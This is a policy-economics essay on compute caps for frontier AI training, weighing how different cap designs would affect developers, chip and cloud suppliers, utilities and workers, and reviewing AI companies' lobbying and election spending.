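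New methods spread from the leading AI companies to others. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders also copy their smaller rivals. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which favours tradable limits on AI computing, argues that the largest companies adopt published research and apply it at a larger scale. Under a common ceiling, they could still copy a training method, but they could not use it to train a bigger model than a smaller rival that had also reached the ceiling.

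Smaller developers can also train on a frontier model's answers, a practice usually called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this cuts the compute they need severalfold, though probably not tenfold. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude this way. But the leading developers can limit distillation by keeping their best models for internal use or selected customers.

Popular products help the leaders too. Sales fund the next training run, and developers learn what to improve from how customers use their models. The leaders also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

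Google has a particular advantage in access to chips because it designs its own and pays little more for them than they cost to make. In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, one of Google's chips offered about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. The figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and they overstate the difference for anyone renting from Google. Even so, a training run at the same compute ceiling would probably cost Google a good deal less than it would cost a challenger that buys from Nvidia.

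But the company with the most compute doesn't always have the best methods. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same as Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/86 of its speculative figure for Grok 4, which xAI had released six months earlier. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the comparison is a little unfair. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that if progress came from sources other than larger pretraining runs, many more companies would reach the frontier and rules triggered by compute would be much less effective. In that case, a cap of either kind would protect the leaders less than the ratios suggest, and would also slow AI less.

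### The developers

The table assumes a permitted growth factor of 2 and a common ceiling that starts at the leader's level.

| Group | Developer-specific cap | Common ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Meta | Can't use their profits to grow faster than rivals | Can match any rival's run but not exceed it |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Keep any lead they have in compute | Save money on training but face more equals |
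| xAI | Starts from a high base | Can't use its full computing power in one run |
| Mistral | Stays far behind | Can catch up if it raises the money |
| Chinese and open-weight developers, if the cap covers them | Lose the most | Have years of room to grow |
| Small developers below a threshold | Free to grow, then stuck | Hardly affected |

A cap would stop Google and Meta from using the large profits of their other businesses to outspend everyone else. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, Hyperion could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the example's limit after one year, in about eight days. Meta could use the site for its own products the rest of the time, but it could not use the extra capacity to train a larger model.

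OpenAI and Anthropic have the most to gain from a developer-specific cap. They depend on selling models, and the cap would stop a richer company from outcompeting them with a much larger training run. A single cap for all developers would also cut their training costs, but more rivals would catch up, and prices would probably fall. If their main goal were to entrench their position, they would ask for limits proportional to each developer's past runs. Neither company has publicly done so, and Amodei's stated preference for slowing only the best models suggests that entrenchment isn't his main goal.

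xAI is a challenger in sales but perhaps not in compute. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is more than seven times its figure for GPT-5, although both are speculative and GPT-5 was probably not OpenAI's largest run. Still, a developer-specific cap might give xAI a larger allowance than companies that sell far more. A common ceiling would suit it less. It owns the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, and would lose the option of making up for weaker methods with a record-breaking run.

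Mistral, a French developer with much less compute than the leaders, is closer to the entrant in the example. A common ceiling would help it only if investors would pay for years of rapid growth. They might be more willing to do so than now, because the training runs Mistral had to match would no longer be growing 5x a year. Under a developer-specific cap, investors would be funding a company that the law kept far behind.

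Small developers would mostly care about the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, a level that only a few companies reach, once or twice a year. If a developer-specific cap exempted everything below 10^26, it would only delay the limit on an entrant's growth. The entrant could grow 5x a year for about 17 months before reaching the threshold, by which time the leader's run would be about 13 times as large. After that, the entrant could only double each year, so the ratio would stay at 13 to 1. If the threshold also doubled every year, the entrant would reach it after two and a half years, when the leader's run would be 5 times as large.

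Many small developers don't need to train frontier models. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) projected that the cost of training a model of any given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years if trends at the time continued. A company satisfied with matching the frontier models of a few years ago might never come near a cap.

### Open-weight and Chinese developers

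Epoch AI's latest overall estimate, from May, found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. The gap in the latest estimate was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A four-month lag is probably at the low end. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, from October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning with furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This is plausible because developers can tune models to public tests. Another Epoch AI analysis found that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average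 of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

These developers have come this close with very little training compute. If a worldwide common ceiling started at 5 × 10^26, a developer starting from Kimi K2.5's estimated compute and growing 5x a year wouldn't reach it for almost five years. Moonshot has released newer models since, so it probably has less room, but still a lot. A worldwide developer-specific cap would limit the same developer to 1.2 × 10^25 in the first year, when the leader could use 10^27. It is hard to see why China would agree to that.

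A cap on American companies alone wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but it might still slow them. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead in capabilities is about 4 to 8 months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Chinese companies make much of their progress by distilling American models and using algorithms that American companies discovered, so a halt would leave them with less to copy. American export controls on chips also slow them. CNAS projected in 2024 that by 2027 the controls, if they worked perfectly, could make training about ten times as expensive for those they cover.

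A cap could hurt the leading closed developers' sales even if open-weight developers stayed four months behind. If the frontier moved at half its recent speed, a four-month lead would be about 4 points on the ECI instead of 8, and customers would have much less reason to pay extra for the leading model.

A smaller gap between closed and open-weight models also has a safety drawback. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, describes the gap in cyber capabilities as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. A common ceiling might slow the arrival of new frontier models and so give defenders longer to prepare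 for each one. But if it also let open-weight developers catch up, defenders would lose part of that extra time. Someone worried mainly about misuse could reasonably accept more entrenchment than someone worried mainly about monopoly.

### Companies that build on models, and customers

A company that builds a product on someone else's model wants several good suppliers who compete on price. A common ceiling should give it more suppliers to choose from, while a developer-specific cap should leave it with fewer. Many companies already use cheaper models for routine work. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that these models can cost up to 50 times less and are good enough for many routine tasks.

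Slower releases would help some of these companies and hurt others. A company that sells a contract-checking tool, for example, would have longer to earn back its investment before a new general model could do the job without it. But a company waiting for a model reliable enough to run its product would have to wait longer.

Customers are split in the same way. The price of a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). Better hardware, more efficient algorithms and economic forces all contributed, and a cap on the largest training runs would leave the first two largely intact. Customers satisfied with the abilities of current models would probably keep getting them for less, especially if developers used spare compute to serve customers. Those who need something no current model can do would lose under either design,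 such as a patient whose disease a better model might help researchers understand. Customers might pay more under a developer-specific cap, because fewer companies could compete at the frontier.

### Whether a compute rule treats companies equally

The AI Futures Project claims that a compute-based slowdown "would apply to all frontier companies equally". The group was comparing this with a system in which assessors judge how risky each company is, and it is mostly right that a hostile government could more easily use such a system against one company.

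The same rule can still burden some companies much more than others. Under the group's example shares, 70% for outside customers and 5% for capability work, a company can use at most 5/70 as much compute for capability work as for serving customers, or about 7%. A leader that uses 700,000 chips to serve customers may use up to 50,000 to improve its models. A challenger with the same number of chips but a tenth of the customers may use only 5,000, and a company that hasn't launched a product may use none. The challenger could raise its limit by giving its service away, but that would be expensive.

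Officials would also have to decide who counts as an outside customer. If people who get AI answers in Google Search or Instagram counted, Google and Meta could comply easily. If they didn't, those two companies might have to devote much of their computing power to paying customers they don't yet have.

A government could use a growth cap to target a company without naming it in the law. Suppose the leading company's largest training run was 10^26 FLOP until March, when it completed one of 5 × 10^26. Under a developer-specific cap, a base date in February would give the company an allowance four fifths smaller than a base date in April. A common ceiling gives officials fewer such choices because it ignores each company's history, though its starting level can still favour some companies.

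## Chipmakers, cloud providers, utilities and builders

A cap that reduces a developer's sales may still help it by holding back its rivals, but most of its suppliers get no such benefit. In the earlier example of four developers racing for a $1 trillion prize, halving their budgets raised their combined expected profit by $375 billion. That gain came entirely from lower spending, and much of the money would otherwise have gone to the companies that sell them chips, rent them computers, generate their electricity and build their data centres. These suppliers earn more when developers buy more, so they do best when every developer is afraid of falling behind.

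Investors apparently reasoned this way on 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier. Nvidia fell more than 3% that morning and Intel, AMD and Marvell fell 5% to 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Chipmakers would then lose the revenue they get from equipping new data centres.

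Shares also fell in Asia and Europe. According to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), the Korean memory maker SK Hynix fell more than 6% and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, more than 4%. Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, which equip data centres, also fell. One day's prices are weak evidence, since oil prices and interest rates were also rising, and Microsoft and Alphabet had been slightly down before the American market opened.

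How much a supplier would lose depends on what the law limits:

| Group | Limit on the largest training runs | Limit on chips | Limit on new data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Little lost while other customers want the chips | Fewer sales, perhaps at higher prices | Fewer sales, but some demand for replacements |
| Large cloud companies | Machines move to other work | Growth stops, existing machines earn more | Growth stops, existing sites earn more |
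| Lenders | Little lost while tenants can pay | Unfinished projects may fail | Unfinished projects may fail, finished ones become safer |
| Electric utilities | Almost nothing lost | Less to build | Much less to build |
| Construction workers | Almost nothing lost | Fewer projects | Most AI projects stop |
| Local governments | Almost nothing lost | Less new tax revenue | Existing revenue stays, new revenue stops |

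### Nvidia's sales

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centre sales made up 93% of that revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia keeps about three quarters of its revenue after the cost of making its products, and it expects revenue to grow by 75% in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027.

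A cap on training runs would not forbid Nvidia from selling chips. Nvidia says demand exceeds supply, so if one customer no longer wanted chips for a huge training run, another would probably buy them for inference. Nvidia would lose sales later if models improved more slowly and attracted fewer paying users.

A limit on chips would hurt Nvidia immediately. If a law froze the number of AI chips sold each year, and prices would otherwise have stayed the same, Nvidia would sell 100 chips for every 175 it had planned. The shortage would raise the price of those 100, which is the one obvious way a chipmaker could profit from a limit. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, the gross profit on 175 chips is $13,125. Nvidia would have to charge about $156 each to earn that on 100 chips. The pricing formula used earlier for AI services implies that the price would rise that far only if the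 elasticity of demand were about 1.25 or less.

Nvidia might not receive the higher price anyway. If the government gave permits to the companies that operate chips, those companies could keep much of the value that the shortage created. Nvidia has also committed to buying $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, $203 billion of it in the coming fiscal year, so under a freeze it could have to pay for memory for chips it wasn't allowed to sell.

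A ban on new data centres would probably hurt Nvidia less at first. Companies that couldn't get more space or electricity would have good reason to replace old chips with more efficient ones. But a ban could also cover replacements. Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on "the construction or upgrading" of AI data centres, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*.

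### Nvidia's power in Washington

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed a slowdown in any form. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," he told CBS News in September (Yeni Şafak, *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'*). He also said companies should never ship unsafe products. He wants no new AI laws, and at a White House lunch he questioned Amodei about his public warnings, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026).

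Most of Nvidia's known lobbying has been about exports. In 2025 it opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful chips to American customers before selling them to China. The bill would have helped many of Nvidia's own customers, but Nvidia wanted to remain free to sell to everyone. The Senate passed the measure that October, but Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill amid White House opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

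The bill's Republican sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop him. He may have been counting all of Nvidia's lobbying. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* puts Nvidia's federal lobbying at $1.25 million in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of $5 million a year. Anthropic spent more that quarter. Nvidia's influence seems to owe more to Huang's friendship with President Trump than to its lobbying. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the two publicly rejected "AI doomers" together in September.

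In 2026 Congress returned to the subject with three broader measures. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott had cleared all three for the final defence bill, after House and Senate leaders had approved them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and would try to stop Chinese companies using such chips remotely in other countries.
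- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would further restrict the chipmaking equipment that foreign companies such as ASML can sell to China.

The three measures were not yet law at the time of that report, because Congress had not released the final text of the defence bill or voted on it. They had a good chance of becoming law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

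In September, Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to press Congress to remove chip provisions from the defense bill, according to a Politico report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Nvidia had won at the same stage a year earlier, when the House and Senate agreed on a final text. But this time the White House had not publicly opposed the measures and had added the provisions on overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

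Nvidia was also unusually weak that autumn, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In its account, Huang had admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, an allegation Beijing calls unfounded. He resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board. The scandal and the Democrats' election victory gave the three measures momentum, but they don't explain all of the support, because the Senate had put the AI Overwatch Act in its version of the defence bill in July.

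This defeat would be weaker evidence about a domestic cap than it might seem. China supplied $2.4 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, about 2% of the total, and Nvidia had already told investors to expect none. A limit on American sales would threaten nearly everything it earns. Nvidia's opponents on exports could also say they were keeping chips from China, whereas in a fight over a domestic cap, Nvidia could accuse its opponents of helping China. The defeat probably shows that Nvidia can lose when both parties see a security threat and the president won't protect the company. Trump would protect it from a domestic cap while he is in office.

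The measures could make an international cap easier to enforce, though that isn't their purpose, because an inspector looking for secret training runs has to know where the chips are. An industry group that includes Nvidia had said tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Then, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign cloud companies outside the largest few to use its software, which can report where chips are.

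### Cloud providers and their lenders

Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn money from growth by renting out computers, but they also own shares in leading developers and train their own models, so a cap could both hurt and help them. If a cap on training reduced Anthropic's spending, Google would lose some future computing sales to Anthropic, though it would still collect on the contracts Anthropic has already signed. As a shareholder, Google would benefit from Anthropic's lower costs, and as a competitor, it could spend less on training its Gemini models.

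Even a ban on new data centres would help these companies in some ways. They would give up growth, but nobody could build rival sites, so they could charge more for the ones they own. Their costs would also fall sharply. Every 10% cut from the $725 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026 would leave them roughly $73 billion more cash a year. Luria compared this to the period after the pandemic, when Amazon built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged as it kept using the ones it had.

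This may be why cloud companies have been less hostile to a slowdown than Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly supported Amodei's September essay, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*. All three companies spend more than Nvidia on federal lobbying, with Amazon spending $4.36 million in the second quarter, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million. Google and Microsoft lobbied mainly on trade, China, taxes and export controls, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms*.

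Companies that mainly rent out capacity have fewer ways to gain from a cap. Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave don't train frontier models, so slower training would not save them money. They would be safe for a while if their customers had signed take-or-pay contracts and could afford to honour them.

Borrowing makes data-centre builders more vulnerable to falling rents. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre, mostly with borrowed money. Each year it collects $2.4 billion in rent, spends $400 million on running costs and owes its lenders $1.6 billion, leaving $400 million for its owners. If rents fell by about 17%, the owners would get nothing, and if they fell further, the company could not pay its lenders in full. A price war after a cap on training could easily cause such a fall wherever contracts were coming up for renewal.

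A lender gets no share of the profit if AI booms, but it may lose its money if a tenant goes bankrupt. It should therefore care more about whether AI developers can pay their rent than about how fast models improve. Lenders to finished data centres could even gain from a ban on new ones, because the buildings that secure their loans would be harder to replace. But lenders to half-built projects could lose nearly everything if the ban stopped construction.

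Nvidia has taken on some of this risk. It has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. If a cap pushed OpenAI into default, Nvidia could lose a major customer and also have to pay part of its rent. Nvidia could afford that, since $105 billion is less than five months of its recent profit, but other guarantors might not be as rich. Nvidia has also signed $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies that include guaranteed minimum rental revenue.

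SpaceX, which now owns xAI, both sells computing capacity and develops AI. Its largest known customer, Anthropic, can leave at short notice, so SpaceX would be among the first to lose business if developers needed less compute. But the same weekend Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, he said he was "highly confident" that SpaceX would launch AI servers into space the following year, so he evidently didn't expect to need less computing power.

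### Electric utilities

In much of the United States, a regulator decides how much an electric utility may charge. It usually lets the utility recover its running costs and the gradual wear on its equipment, and adds a percentage return on the money invested:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + allowed return × capital invested

The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) that a utility profits from each extra dollar of capital if its allowed return is higher than the return investors would have accepted. The utility may therefore build equipment even when it could serve its customers more cheaply another way.

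Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a power plant and lines for a data centre. It borrows half at 5% and raises the rest from shareholders, who would accept a return of 8% a year, but the regulator allows 10%. In the first year customers pay $25 million in interest, $50 million to shareholders and, if the equipment lasts 30 years, $33 million for depreciation. The shareholders get $10 million more than they would have accepted. If the utility bought the same power from another company, it could normally pass the cost on to customers but would earn no return on it. It would therefore prefer to build, even if buying saved customers $20 million a year.

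This incentive weakens when market interest rates rise and regulators are slow to raise the allowed return. Regulators can also refuse to let a utility charge for wasteful projects. But a utility that earns a generous return has good reason to want new data centres, because they let it justify a lot of building.

A cap on training runs would hardly affect a utility, because chips use electricity in much the same way whether they train models or process customers' questions. A utility would lose much more from a limit on chips or new data centres, because it would have less demand to build for.

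Nobody knows how much electricity data centres will need. In 2024 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres had used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. A utility that builds for the top of that range may end up with plants it doesn't need, and its other customers may have to pay for them. In the example, if the data centre never opened and the utility served a million households, each household would owe about $108 in the first year.

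Households and politicians have therefore pushed to make data centres pay their own way. A permitting law that Congress sent to Trump on 1 December would require them to pay for new power lines and other grid upgrades. Mint's *What’s in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump’s Desk* cites an estimate by the consulting firm Grid Strategies that this could cost developers as much as $6 billion a year. That is less than 1% of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026, so it would probably not slow them much. The House had already passed a narrower bill on the same problem, the Ratepayer Protection Act.

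California's governor signed seven data-centre bills in September, three of which shift grid costs from households to data-centre operators, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). In June, federal regulators told six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. Some developers have also offered to pay grid costs. Anthropic said in February that it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, but it is still working out how to handle capacity it leases in existing ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

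Utilities should prefer to pay for a data centre's new power line themselves and recover the money through a long contract with the data centre, because they then earn a return on the investment. If the data centre pays up front, the utility has invested nothing and normally earns no return. The long contract also protects households, as long as the data centre honours it.

### Construction unions and local governments

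Construction workers earn money from data centres mainly while building them, so, like chipmakers, they need new projects every year. Local governments can tax a finished data centre and its machines for as long as they stay there. A cap on training runs would not directly threaten either the workers or the local governments. A ban on new data centres would put some construction workers out of work within months, but towns that already had data centres would keep most of their tax revenue from them.

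The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said the moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would eliminate "hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs" and billions of dollars in local tax revenue. By its own figures, American data centres supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in taxes in 2023.

These figures are of little use for judging a cap on AI compute. The "supported" jobs in such estimates usually include people at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their wages. The figures also cover every kind of data centre, including those that run websites and bank accounts, and they date from before most of the AI building boom. A limit on frontier training would affect almost none of those jobs. Even a moratorium on AI data centres would mostly prevent new jobs rather than end existing ones, except in construction.

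Labour unions, the clean-energy industry and the fossil-fuel industry all supported the permitting law, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. Opponents warned that it would make data centres easier to build. But the law also speeds up pipeline and power-line projects, so the unions' support doesn't show what position they would take on AI alone.

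One condition for lifting Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium is a law requiring union labour on data-centre projects. A construction union might accept a short pause in exchange for a guaranteed share of the work afterwards, but its members would be without that work in the meantime, and Congress might take years to pass the law.

### Suppliers that could change sides

A chipmaker might accept a cap on training if it expected to sell more chips for inference. Billy Leung, an investment strategist at Global X, argued in September that pacing "does not really change the money being spent on chips, power and infrastructure", and would give companies more time to earn money from what they had built. Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama (2026), in *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*, reported that other investors also doubted that slower progress at the frontier would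 reduce spending for long. Luria, by contrast, predicted that the cloud companies would stop building. The two sides disagree mostly about whether customers would keep wanting more AI if the models improved slowly.

The analyst Dan Ives suggested that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and others could use the time to catch up, and would need chips to do it. Their catching up would not by itself replace the lost training demand. In the earlier example, the largest runs of the leader, the challenger and the entrant after three years total 7.7 × 10^28 FLOP without a cap. Under a common ceiling that doubles each year, they total 9.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about an eighth as much, even though the challenger has caught up. Inference and smaller experiments would have to make up the difference, and Nvidia would have to win that business against chips that some of its largest customers now design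 themselves.

Owning part of a developer is less likely to change a chipmaker's mind about a cap. In September, Nvidia was reported to be discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic. At Anthropic's November valuation of about $2 trillion, the full amount would buy about 0.5% of the company. If a cap made Anthropic worth $100 billion more, Nvidia's share of the gain would be about $500 million, less than half a day of its revenue.

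Utilities are easier to win over. Many could sign contracts that make a data centre pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the electricity. A utility with such a contract would lose little if a cap left the data centre half empty. It would still want to build its next power plant, so it would have reason to accept a limit on training but resist one on data centre construction.

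## What the leading developers have lobbied for and done

Nvidia's opposition to a slowdown is easy to understand because it serves the company's interests. The leading developers' motives are harder to judge. A company might ask for limits to shut out rivals, to escape a race it can't leave on its own, or to appeal to voters and recruits. Its spending and product decisions are better evidence of what it wants than its statements, especially when it has something to lose.

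### What each account predicts

The three accounts of the developers' motives imply different positions on limits. In the entrenchment account, the leading developers want limits that hold back their rivals. In the investment account, they have bought too much compute to accept a limit that would constrain them. In the race account, they would accept a limit that constrains everyone, whether to save money or to avoid a catastrophe.

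| Conduct | Entrenchment | Investment | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that bind the company itself | Supports them if they cost rivals more | Opposes them, or backs mild ones to prevent harsher ones | Supports them if they bind every rival |
| Costs borne alone | Avoids them | Avoids them | Accepts small ones, and larger ones only if it fears catastrophe and has a lead |
| Buying compute while asking for limits | Keeps buying | Keeps buying and resists the limits | Keeps buying until a limit covers everyone |
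| Election spending | Backs candidates who favour rules that are hard on rivals | Backs candidates who oppose limits | Backs candidates who would pass shared limits |

All three accounts predict that developers will keep buying compute, so the purchases don't prove that a call for limits is insincere, though critics often treat them as proof. Data centres take years to build, and a developer that stopped buying too early would fall behind if the law never came. Sacrifices that a developer makes when its competitors don't are much better evidence of whether it is sincere. But holding back a product is weaker evidence if the product might get the developer sued, because any sensible company would do the same.

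### Bills in California, New York and Congress

The best early test of the developers' positions was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The legislature passed it in August 2024, so companies had to take positions on a rule that needed only Governor Gavin Newsom's signature to become law. He vetoed it a month later. OpenAI lobbied against the bill fifteen months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential" (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025, *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*). Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it.

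In 2025 OpenAI proposed that any federal requirements be voluntary, and Axios (2025) described a general shift among top AI companies away from "begging for regulation". *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* (Birnbaum, February 2026) reported that OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied aggressively against state safety rules. OpenAI now says it supports several state efforts, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These laws emphasise transparency, including public reports on how developers assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic supported SB 53 and has backed New York's approach.

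The largest change came on 9 September 2026, when *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules covering testing, outside assessments, cybersecurity and incident reports. OpenAI wants these rules to apply to a few well-funded developers and to spare startups, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). It also wants governments to define when developers should slow or stop work on systems they can't adequately protect. A company trying to burden small rivals wouldn't ask to exempt startups, but one worried about a large rival such as Meta might.

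On the same day, OpenAI backed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Supporting them required very little of OpenAI. Newsom signed two of the bills that day. SB 813 sets up a way to approve independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to hire any, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. A third bill, AB 1864, regulates companies that make or supply synthetic DNA. Only SB 1119, which requires child-safety audits of companion chatbots, seemed likely to put direct duties on a company like OpenAI, and it doesn't address the pace of development.

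The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make frontier developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. CBS News reports that OpenAI has backed the requirement for independent audits (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill came out of a larger draft that would also override, for at least three years, state laws on how developers build models.

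OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws, known as pre-emption. In June 2026, OpenAI still held that only the federal government should regulate AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also writes, in passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that complying with an AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

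Brennan and colleagues had feared the opposite, warning in 2025 that Amodei's call for transparency rules could lead to a weak federal standard that displaced stricter state laws. They compared it to Washington state's facial-recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and made audits optional when many campaigners wanted to ban police use. An incumbent looking for protection would normally want a single national rule and a shield from liability, so Amodei's position counts against the entrenchment account. It doesn't refute that account, because a small company would also find fifty sets of state rules harder to follow than Anthropic would.

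Amodei's November essay also backed the three chip measures in the defence bill. That support doesn't help distinguish between the accounts, because the measures would handicap Chinese competitors while barely hurting Anthropic, and someone who feared a race with China would also want them.

### Lobbying budgets

Both companies set new records for federal lobbying in each of the first three quarters of 2026. The figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026):

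| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
| April–June | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| July–September | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic spent about as much on lobbying in the third quarter as it earns in 15 minutes. Meta spent the most of the big technology companies in the first quarter, when it had 86 lobbyists and Google's parent, Alphabet, had 88. Fortune (2026) calculated that each of the two had about one lobbyist for every six members of Congress.

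The companies' disclosures also list subjects but not which side the company took. In the third quarter Anthropic lobbied on export controls, online child safety and a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight, cybersecurity tests, copyright and antitrust protection for competitors who share information. Both members of a cartel and companies trying to coordinate on safety would want that protection. None of the subjects reported from either filing is a limit on training compute.

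Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that AI companies lobby as much to deter regulation as to win government support for their growth (relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026). Her claim would fit the investment account, but the filings alone can't confirm it.

### Election money

Election spending shows a much clearer split. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It wants a single national standard and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", which would include almost any binding cap. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz,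 which owns part of OpenAI, and its two founders gave a combined $50 million.

The group's best-known victory was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the group spent $8 million to help defeat him in a congressional primary in June. OpenAI said the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, but its policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group. People close to OpenAI therefore helped fund the campaign against Bores in the same year that OpenAI listed the RAISE Act among the laws it supports.

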